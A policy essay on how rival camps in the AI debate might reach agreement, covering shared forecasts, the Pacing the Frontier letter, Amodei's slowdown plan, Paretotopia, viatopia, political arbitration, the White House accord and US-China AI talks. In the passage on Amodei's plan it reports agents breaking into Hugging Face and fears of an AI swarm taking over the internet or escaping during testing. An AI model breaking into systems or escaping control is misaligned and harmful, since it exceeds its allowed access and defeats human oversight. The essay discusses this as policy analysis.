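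Most of these points depend on what the writers call strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI automates one part of a job, people will move to another part, and companies will hand over tasks slowly as they come to trust the systems. They also agree that the world would not be normal at all if somebody built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

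The other three forecasts concern benchmarks (standard tests of AI), the arrival of strong AGI and the overall importance of AI. The writers give different reasons or draw different conclusions even where they agree, both on these forecasts and on policy:

| Point of agreement | *AI 2027* writers | *Normal Technology* writers |
|---|---|---|
| AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | Some benchmarks are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | High scores do not mean that AI can do the job the benchmark represents |
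| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and AI may still fail at simple tasks | Their median dates for strong AGI are 2030, 2033 and 2035 | They do not expect strong AGI any time soon |
| AI will be at least as important as the internet | Something more important than any earlier technology will follow very quickly | Slow adoption will limit its effects, as with earlier technologies |
| Alignment is unsolved, so people also need other ways to control AI | Other controls will probably fail against superhuman AI, so solving alignment is essential | Other controls will help manage the effects of AI |
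| AI must not control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons | People might hand over important decisions later, after rigorous proof of safety | Controlling AI will remain work for humans |
| Rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous | AI that improves itself could cause an explosion in capabilities | A lack of real-world data and other bottlenecks could slow such progress down |

Both groups also want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test frontier models during and after training, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. They want governments to build enough expertise to follow what the companies are doing. They also think it is generally good for AI products to spread through the economy, partly because people learn about the risks by using them.

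The essay mentions that AI could outscore the best humans on existing benchmarks in 2027 or 2028, perhaps even on ARC-AGI, which is meant to measure progress towards AGI. We couldn't tell from high scores which group is right about what benchmarks mean, because both groups expect high scores.

Some of the other forecasts were already in doubt by late 2026. The writers expected AI research to accelerate only moderately before strong AGI, with AI serving mostly as a tool. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) claims that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. If he is right, either this forecast was wrong or strong AGI is closer than most of the writers thought. Amodei has inside knowledge of his company's research, but his company also sells the AI he is describing.

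The writers also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* already credits the leading AI companies with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids. If that claim holds up, the forecast may have failed more than two years early, though this depends on how much people guided the work. It is too early to judge the writers' forecast that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

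Narayanan and Kapoor had written that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself recursively. That warning makes the essay more useful than a list of shared recommendations, because readers can watch for the event that would end the agreement. The writers also said they were working together on ways to measure which of the two futures is approaching.

Their agreement on policy is more limited. None of the eleven points specifies what an auditor must find before a company has to stop training a model. *AI 2027* says that controls could fail as AI becomes superhuman, so its writers would have reason to demand a halt when Narayanan and Kapoor might still want to improve the controls. The essay also came from a handful of researchers who gave up nothing by agreeing, whereas a company that accepted the same points would have to open its models to auditors.

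### Red lines and a slower pace

Opponents may find it easier to agree on what they want to avoid than on what they want. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that nearly all value systems count extinction or mass suffering as bad, while people disagree widely about what flourishing means.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines relied on this kind of agreement. More than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, issued it in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross and on ways to enforce them. Possible red lines included AI control over nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without human approval. Some employees of leading AI companies signed as individuals.

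Someone who wants superintelligence and someone who wants to ban it can agree not to let AI launch nuclear missiles. A red line against "AI that humans cannot control" would be much harder to apply, because they would disagree about whether a given system had crossed it. A month before the deadline, the US and China had set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauds the hotline, but it does not prohibit any use of AI.

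*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an employee letter published in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing frontier AI development. It did not ask anyone to use these tools yet. The letter warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outpace human understanding and control. Society might need more time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

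One copy of the letter lists 1,171 signatories, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 the day after its release. He cites a tally of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its AI lab, DeepMind. Based on LinkedIn staff numbers, these were 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of employees. Most employees did not sign, but the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was notably absent. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then supported the idea as companies, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply.

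The signatories had very different reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wanted everyone to slow down together. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what the tools should look like and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start on their own before the government got involved.

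Mowshowitz explains how the wording made this possible. The drafters separated preparing to slow down from actually slowing down, and wrote of "pacing" rather than a pause or shutdown. They also left out the full extent of the danger, so nobody had to endorse a particular view of it. This is a clear example of an incompletely theorized agreement. The letter also let each signatory see how many colleagues shared the concern, which Schulman considered its main value. But Gao and Sawyer would probably disagree over the first proposal to actually slow down.

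In September, Amodei went further and called for slowing down now. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of powerful AI from models that weak, but that today's models would make the extra time useful. He also cites the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and fears that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He believes even one or two more years for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

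His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

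Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman agreed to adopt it at OpenAI, though Mowshowitz finds that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised. Demis Hassabis, whom press reports describe as either the current or former head of Google's AI work, supported Amodei and linked the plan to his own proposal for an industry standards body. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse but would do little about a swarm that escapes during testing.

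The second step also needs the US government, because competitors who agree to limit their progress could break antitrust law. Amodei asked for a limited exemption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών της τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση*. President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after the essay appeared. Duster (2026), in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, reports that Trump blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen and argued that whoever wins AI wins. House Speaker Mike Johnson criticised the idea that Congress should act. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes Congress as divided and inactive, and considers major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident.

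China's objection was almost the reverse of Trump's. Alberto quotes the state newspaper *Global Times* as calling the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given it some grounds for that reading. He insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the US, and supports limiting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA* reports that Chinese President Xi Jinping called for open-source AI and a world pact on AI governance at a summit in New Delhi. Amodei and Xi both want international coordination, but Xi would share technology that Amodei wants to keep from China.

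Parties can join an incompletely theorized agreement for different reasons, but each needs at least one. Trump and Xi each thought the slowdown would help the other side, so neither had a reason to join. A measure that both governments could check might do better, but it would have to leave their relative positions roughly as they are.

Some industry critics who share the fear of a race also objected. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but he objects to letting AI companies police themselves and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf could support a slowdown imposed by law and oppose an identical one that Amodei and Altman arranged between themselves. People who agree on a measure can therefore still fail to reach an agreement because they dispute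 who should administer it.

The parties would still have to agree on when to speed up again. Suppose all the companies slow down and, two years later, independent evaluators judge a much more powerful model safe. Amodei would presumably expect permission to continue, while people who never want superintelligence would still say no, and the agreement would end.

### Abundance and Paretotopia

The parties could try to agree on rules that let them all pursue their own futures, rather than agree on one measure after another. Eric Drexler, one of the two main opponents in the nanotechnology quarrel, proposes using wealth to make this attractive. If AI makes the world vastly richer, nearly everyone could get most of what they want, and fighting over the rest would no longer be worth the risk. He calls the result Paretotopia, after "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that makes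 somebody better off and nobody worse off.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* groups Paretotopia with similar proposals and adds two conditions. AI agents could act as cheap negotiators that find trading partners, check facts and help enforce deals, making many more bargains practical. Defence must also take fewer resources than attack, or somebody could profit by robbing the people who cooperate.

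An invented example shows why wealth could matter so much. Two parties can split a stock of resources S equally or gamble for all of it at even odds. Each values an amount x at ln(1+x), a natural logarithm that rises more and more slowly as x grows. Splitting gives each party a value of ln(1+S/2). Gambling gives each an expected value of ½ ln(1+S), because the loser gets nothing and ln(1) is zero.

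| Stock | Value of x | Splitting | Gambling at even odds | Chance of winning needed to prefer the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ln(1+x) | 0.405 | 0.347 | above 58% |
| 1,000 | ln(1+x) | 6.22 | 3.45 | above 90% |
| 1,000 | x | 500 | 500 | above 50% |

If the parties have 1 unit of resources to divide, they only slightly prefer splitting it to gambling on winning it all. If they have 1,000 units, half is worth nearly as much to each party as the whole, so a party would need a 90% chance of winning before it preferred to gamble.

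In the last row, every additional unit is worth as much as the one before, so splitting has no advantage, however large the stock becomes. Such parties can still have a reason to avoid a fight, because fighting does damage. If it destroyed a tenth of the stock, gambling would be worth only 450. But a modest increase in the chance of winning, to about 56%, would make up for the loss.

It isn't obvious which row describes the parties to the AI dispute. A person may be content with a fortune, but a company that tries to maximise its profits or a state that fears its rival may not be. Some people also believe that a universe with twice as many happy beings is twice as good, so they would always have a use for more resources.

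Status is another difficulty, because only one party can be first. Suppose each party in the example gains 6 extra units of value from being the sole leader and nothing from a tie. With a stock of 1,000, gambling is then worth 6.45 (3.45 plus half of 6), which is more than the 6.22 from splitting. Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins is about this kind of prize. If he and Xi care enough about leading, no amount of wealth will persuade them to share.

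Even parties who would happily share later might fight now. With a stock of 1, anyone who estimates their chance of winning at 60% already prefers to gamble. They would hold back for future wealth only if they believed it was coming and that their rivals would share it. A company or state that expects AI to give it a decisive advantage may also put its chances well above 90%. The overview warns of a last scramble for position just before abundance would have made it pointless.

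The division would probably not be equal, either. Two parties can make every trade that benefits both and still end up with 999 units and 1 unit, if that is roughly how they started. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which wants to shift power towards marginalised communities, would hardly accept a future in which nobody loses but the present owners keep nearly everything. Some goods cannot be divided at all. Two religious groups that claim the same holy site could draw lots for it, but somebody would have to make the loser accept the result.

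### Liberal pluralism and the right to leave

Liberal pluralists hold as a moral principle that nobody, however wise or well-intentioned, may impose a way of life on others. They apply this to superintelligent AI too, even if it is sure it has found the right values. Communities could organise themselves very differently as long as their members were free to leave. One community might ban nearly all AI while its neighbours merged their minds with machines.

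This would require an overlapping consensus in Rawls's sense. Everyone would have to accept, each for their own reasons, that people may leave, but nobody would have to approve of how their neighbours live. The community without AI could think its neighbours are deluded and still protect their right to live as they do.

A right to leave needs somebody to enforce it. Courts and police can do this within a state because they are usually stronger than the people they restrain. After superintelligence arrives, a community with far more capable AI might ignore a court. An enforcer strong enough to stop it would have power over everyone, and nobody could leave the enforcer's reach. So the parties would still have to agree on who holds that power and who can remove the holder, one of the questions pluralism was supposed to let them avoid.

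The enforcer would also have to decide when a community is dominating its members. Liberal states already face this problem with religious schooling, where some people see state intervention as protecting the child and others see it as contempt for the parents' way of life. Digital minds would make the problem harder because somebody could design a mind that never wanted to leave, however badly its life went. The right to leave would not protect such a mind. To prevent this, the enforcer would have to control what kinds of minds people may create.

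Communities could also disappear without any coercion. If one way of life produced much more wealth or attracted more young people, the others might shrink until little variety remained. A liberal pluralist would accept this if people had chosen freely, but a community that could not survive economically without superintelligent AI might reasonably say it had no choice.

The right to leave is more useful in disputes about how to live than in the dispute over whether anyone may build superintelligence. If the people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone are right, moving to another community would not save anyone. Pluralism could therefore settle what happens after the parties agree that a system is safe enough to build, but they would need another way to reach that agreement.

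### Viatopia

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes that society aim for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which very good futures remain within reach. People would first reduce the risk of catastrophe and avoid irreversible choices, then take their time to work out what they ultimately want. Viatopia is meant to be temporary, whereas liberal pluralists may want to keep their rules forever.

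The argument for waiting rests on moral uncertainty. People have been confident in the past about values that now seem monstrous, so we should expect to be wrong about some of ours. Waiting loses some time if our values turn out to be right, but if humanity permanently spreads mistaken values, perhaps with the help of AI, nobody may be able to correct them.

Several parties to the AI dispute could accept this for the time being. People who say "not yet" to superintelligence already want something similar, and people who say "never" could join them during the wait. Accelerationists would object to the delay, which does real harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and anyone who expects AI to soon cure most diseases has strong reasons to keep the delay short.

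Viatopia's first step may also require the kind of large decisions that its period of reflection was meant to postpone. To bring the risk of catastrophe close to zero, people might have to create powerful global institutions and decide who may deploy advanced AI, and these decisions may be hard to reverse. Someone must also decide when the reflection is over, and whoever benefits from the interim arrangements will be tempted to prolong them.

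Constitutions may offer a partial model, since people can change them but only with broad support. A rule against irreversible decisions could be amended the same way. But the harder it is to amend, the more it resembles the permanent choice it was supposed to prevent.

Paretotopia, liberal pluralism and viatopia describe a stable arrangement but not how to reach it, a weakness the overview finds in most hopeful visions. Before that arrangement exists, AI is advancing quickly, nobody has built the necessary institutions, and several parties could still seize power. The overview suggests developing tools that would help with almost any vision, such as better ways to forecast, negotiate and verify what others are doing. The signatories of the July letter asked for similar tools. People could build these without first choosing among the futures, but slowing AI across the whole frontier would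 require the cooperation of the American and Chinese governments. In September 2026, neither government supported Amodei's plan to do so.

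## Letting a political authority decide between visions

Some conflicts remain after the parties have agreed on everything they can. A company that intends to build superintelligence and a campaign to stop anyone from ever building it may understand each other perfectly, but they cannot both succeed. People who favour political arbitration think that an authority with a political mandate should then choose between them, and that voters should be able to remove it if it chooses badly.

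People sometimes need a common course of action even though they disagree about what it should be. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, calls this situation "the circumstances of politics". Many disagreements don't require a common course of action. Neighbours of different religions, for example, can each go to their own place of worship. But a country cannot both permit and forbid the training of the same AI model.

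Requiring everyone to agree also favours those who like the present course, because companies keep training models while the parties talk and any party can veto a change. Sweden's forest owners had a similar advantage, since they could keep managing their land while the others discussed who should decide about it.

Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, explained authority using the example of an arbitrator. Two people bring her a dispute, and she weighs the reasons that apply to them. Once she has decided, they act on her decision instead of their own judgement, because otherwise there would have been no point in asking her. Raz thought people should normally accept an authority only if following it helps them do what they already have reason to do. A government could pass this test on AI if every company would prefer a slower pace but none dares to slow down alone, because a law can bind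 them all. It could also fail, because officials usually know less about the models than the companies do.

The losers must also accept the result. In the 1980s, the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and the courts, and found that their opinion of these authorities depended more on whether the procedure had seemed fair than on whether they had won. That is encouraging for arbitration, but most of those cases were minor. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone is unlikely to accept a decision to build it just because the procedure was fair.

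### Three points at which an authority decides

Someone sets the mandate and the guest list before anyone meets. A government that asks how companies can build superintelligence safely has already ruled out a halt, and one that invites only companies will probably not hear a halt proposed. The organisers of the RAND workshop made such a choice when they kept existential risk off the agenda.

Somebody has to deal with deadlocks during drafting. Suppose a group writing rules for audits cannot agree on whether a failed test should block a model's release. The chair can pick one of the two texts, send both to a minister, or drop the subject. Dropping it in effect favors one side, because the rules would then let a company release a model that had failed.

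At the end, a political authority chooses among the finished visions. A parliament might receive three and adopt one, combine two or reject them all. This is the most visible decision but often not the most important, because whoever narrowed ten ideas to three may have had more influence than the members who voted.

### A vote in which the order decides

Whoever runs a decision process can have a lot of power over the outcome. In a hypothetical example, three camps with one vote each must choose between company-led development (A), state-run development (B) and an international halt (C).

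- The companies rank them A, C, B. They would rather stop along with their rivals than lose their business to the state.
- The governments rank them B, A, C. They want control, but would sooner leave AI to companies than go without it.
- Civil society ranks them C, B, A. If development must continue, it prefers a developer that voters can remove.

When the three groups vote on two options at a time, every vote splits two to one. The governments and civil society choose B over A, the companies and the governments choose A over C, and the companies and civil society choose C over B. Every option loses to another, so the majority has no favourite. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

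Suppose the chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the remaining one. There are three possible orders:

| First vote | Second vote | Winner | Winner if all camps vote tactically |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B: B wins | B against C: C wins | C, the halt | A |
| B against C: C wins | C against A: A wins | A, company-led development | B |
| A against C: A wins | A against B: B wins | B, state-run development | C |

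If everyone votes sincerely, the option the chair introduces last always wins. Taking the options in alphabetical order would make the halt win, perhaps without the chair realizing that the order decided it.

The last column assumes that every camp knows the others' rankings and thinks ahead. In the first row, the governments can see that voting for B will lead to C, their worst outcome. If they vote for A instead, A wins the first vote and then beats C. Tactical voting changes which option wins under each order, but a chair who expects it can still get any result by choosing a different order.

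Other ways of counting do not help here. Each option is ranked first once, second once and third once, so a system that gives two points for first place and one for second produces a three-way tie. More generally, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a short list of modest conditions in every case.

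But not every three-way conflict is a cycle. If the companies preferred state-run development to a halt, B would beat both other options and win whatever the order of the votes, as long as everyone voted sincerely. Organisers can look for such an option by asking for full rankings before the vote. They can also look for a new one, such as company-led development under a state licence, although whoever is allowed to add options has power too.

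Arbitration can happen without anyone announcing it. A facilitator who merges two drafts, or a chair who decides what to vote on first, may settle the conflict while everyone believes that the group did. It is better for an identifiable authority to make such choices openly and give its reasons, because the losing side then knows whom to hold responsible and can challenge the reasoning. Before the work begins, stakeholders can agree on an arbitration clause that states who decides and when.

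### The French Citizens' Convention for Climate

In November 2018, a planned rise in fuel tax set off the yellow vest protests across France. President Emmanuel Macron answered with a national debate and then, in April 2019, promised that a group of randomly selected citizens would work out climate measures.

His government asked the citizens to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". They could not change the target. The organisers selected 150 people by lot and balanced the group by sex, age, education, occupation and place of residence. Companies and environmental groups could address the citizens but had no vote, so the convention avoided a negotiation between the organised opponents.

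The citizens met for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020, in working groups on housing, transport, food, consumption and work. They adopted 149 proposals and voted down one, which called for a 28-hour working week.

Macron had promised to send the proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. On 29 June 2020 he accepted 146 of them and rejected three: a motorway speed limit of 110 kilometres per hour, a 4% tax on large dividends and a new preamble to the constitution. He explained his reasons publicly, saying for example that the tax would discourage investment.

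The government and parliament then weakened many of the proposals he had accepted. The citizens wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train takes less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected only three routes. They wanted a tax on new cars heavier than 1,400 kilograms, but the government set the threshold at 1,800. They wanted to require owners to renovate their buildings by 2040, but the law instead gradually bans landlords from renting out the homes that waste the most energy.

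Parliament passed the Climate and Resilience Law in July 2021. A planned referendum on adding climate protection to the first article of the constitution never took place because the National Assembly and the Senate could not agree on the wording.

In February 2021, the citizens met again and graded the government. On average, they gave it 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals and 2.5 for whether its decisions would bring France closer to the target. The government said it had taken up most of the proposals at least in part, while the environmental news site Reporterre counted only about one in ten as faithfully adopted.

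A president and a parliament are entitled to reject what 150 unelected people propose, and somebody had to weigh the proposals against jobs and public spending. The promise of "no filter" caused the trouble because it led the citizens to believe the choice was already theirs. After the three open refusals, ministries and both chambers made the remaining cuts one by one, which made it hard to tell who had decided what.

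### The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

EU legislators had already decided to let companies offer general-purpose AI models when they invited others to draft the detailed rules. Their AI Act of 2024 gives these companies duties, with stricter ones for the makers of the most capable models, but it describes the duties in broad terms and leaves the details to a code of practice. A group that wanted a halt could help write the safety rules, but it could not reopen the question of whether to build the models.

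The European Commission's AI Office invited interested parties to apply. Nearly 1,000 took part in the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, including AI developers, smaller firms, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. The Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups on transparency and copyright, the assessment of severe risks, measures against those risks, and governance inside the companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on measures against severe risks.

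The participants commented and the chairs wrote the text, without a vote. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

One change shows how much the chairs could decide. Early drafts required makers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks to consider. The final code requires all these companies to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The chairs had to choose between two meanings of safety, much like those Wang found in American policy, and they gave priority to preventing catastrophe.

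Companies also had better access than their critics. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants could do little in meetings except submit questions and upvote other people's. The chairs had a practical reason to consult the companies, because the code would have failed if none of them signed it. But copyright holders also complained about the final code, so the companies' access may have shifted the result.

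About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Meta declined, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Companies can decline to sign, but they must then show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, and fines for violations can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This explains why so many competitors accepted a text that none of them had written. They had to comply with the law either way, whereas a company that refuses a purely voluntary agreement takes on no obligations.

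### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The White House began with a much narrower group when President Trump invited the heads of large technology companies to discuss how to control AI on 29 September 2026. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the event. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

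Six companies signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The accord is one page long, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), an overview by another law firm, Baker Botts, lists four layers of control. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories met officials again on 3 December and set dates for the four layers.

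| Layer | What the companies promised | Dates set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
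| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Committee of the board | Review the audit reports and make sure that the company fixes what they reveal | "Aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the accord easier to check, because by February anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. But each company writes its own standards and hires its own auditor, and its directors decide what to do about a bad report. As Baker Botts describes them, the four layers don't oblige a company to publish the report or to stop a model that fails. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

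Many parties to the dispute did not sign, including Microsoft, Amazon, all civil society groups and all foreign developers. Congress had no part in it either. Baker Botts mentions criticism that the controls are unclear and do not seem to apply to the rest of the industry.

The accord did very little to arbitrate between competing visions. Trump chose company-led development and asked the companies how they would manage it. Supporters of a halt or of binding law had no chance to argue their case there, and Trump did not have to explain why he rejected it.

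On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials that will consult public interest groups, consumers and religious organisations as well as companies. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that the force has 120 days, until early February 2027, to describe the risks and opportunities of AI. It will also consider whether existing liability law can hold AI companies responsible for harm.

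### Captured and partisan arbiters

Critics of arbitration doubt that the arbiter will be impartial. In the voting example, governments were one of the three camps, and they would get the state-run development they wanted if they also set the order of the votes. Real governments hope that AI will bring them tax revenue, better weapons and an advantage over their rivals, so they have a stake in the disputes they might be asked to decide.

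Companies can also capture an arbiter, gaining so much influence over it that it serves them instead of the public. People usually associate capture with weak rules, but strict rules can also serve a company if its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow them. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for this kind of "moat". The FTC is also investigating several leading AI companies for possible deception and risks to consumers, according to Baker Botts. It can compel testimony and documents, so the companies that Trump trusts to police themselves still face an authority with legal powers. But Ferguson is also a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which limits his independence from the White House.

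Even a political authority free of company influence can listen to only some of the public. Trump, for example, opposes binding safety rules although most Americans want the government to keep such rules. Voters can punish him or his party for this, but elections are a crude way to do so because people also vote on prices, immigration and other issues.

Spreading the decision over several bodies makes capture harder. In the EU, the Commission proposed the AI Act, the Parliament and the member states amended it, and outside experts wrote the code. The process took more than four years, from April 2021 to July 2025, which is slow for a technology that changes quickly.

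### Reversal after elections

A new government can undo what the old one decided. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Statutes last longer, but they aren't permanent either. France's Climate and Resilience Law extended low-emission zones, where cities ban the most polluting cars, but in 2025 the National Assembly voted to abolish the zones.

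Even the same political authority may change course. In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government would examine frontier models before their release. According to Crowell & Moring, the White House appears to have moved in the opposite direction with the September accord, which leaves the checking to the companies.

Policy could change again after the Republican losses in the November midterm elections. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump could veto such a law. Companies deciding now what to build in two years cannot know which policy will apply then.

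One reason losers accept political decisions is that they may win the next election and reverse them. A later parliament can repeal a tax or a speed limit. It can also lift a halt, though it cannot undo the harm that the delay has already done. But if one government permits superintelligence and it escapes human control, the next government cannot reverse the result. An unsure arbiter therefore has the same reason as supporters of viatopia to avoid irreversible choices.

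### No arbiter above states

No authority can choose between American and Chinese visions of AI. The United Nations Security Council can bind states, but the US and China each have a veto. The International Court of Justice can judge only states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The two governments therefore have to negotiate, and either can leave the talks.

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not survive the change of government in Washington. The lack of an arbiter between the two countries and the risk that a new government would reverse course therefore made each other worse. The two leading AI powers then went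 more than two years without official talks on AI, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round took place in September, during trade talks in the US. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led that round.

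During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue", according to their statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The next round was due by November according to the White House statement and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and in November according to the Chinese statement.

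On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, but warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules restricting China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

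Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced that the presidents had also reached an understanding about military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying both that humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The second description would let an AI act alone in smaller operations, and neither description specifies whether the human must make the decision or only be informed of it.

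VOA reports that Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI does not appear in any written statement from their talks. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) adds that neither government has explained how it would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure may come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits define which decisions belong to humans.

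Public statements also did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two sides had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). In early December it was still unclear whether that round had taken place.

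Several researchers think such talks can last if they stay modest. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that older arrangements, such as the two countries' military consultations on safety at sea, can survive when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit the talks to exchanging technical practices on shared dangers, such as cyberattacks, and would leave out export controls. They also want technical experts to sit beside senior officials, because they think the wrong mix of people contributed to the failure in Geneva.

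Gilad Abiri goes further in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese magazine Caixin. He proposes that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which could lead to common requirements for companies in both countries. But Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so he would probably resist anything that looks like a joint rule.

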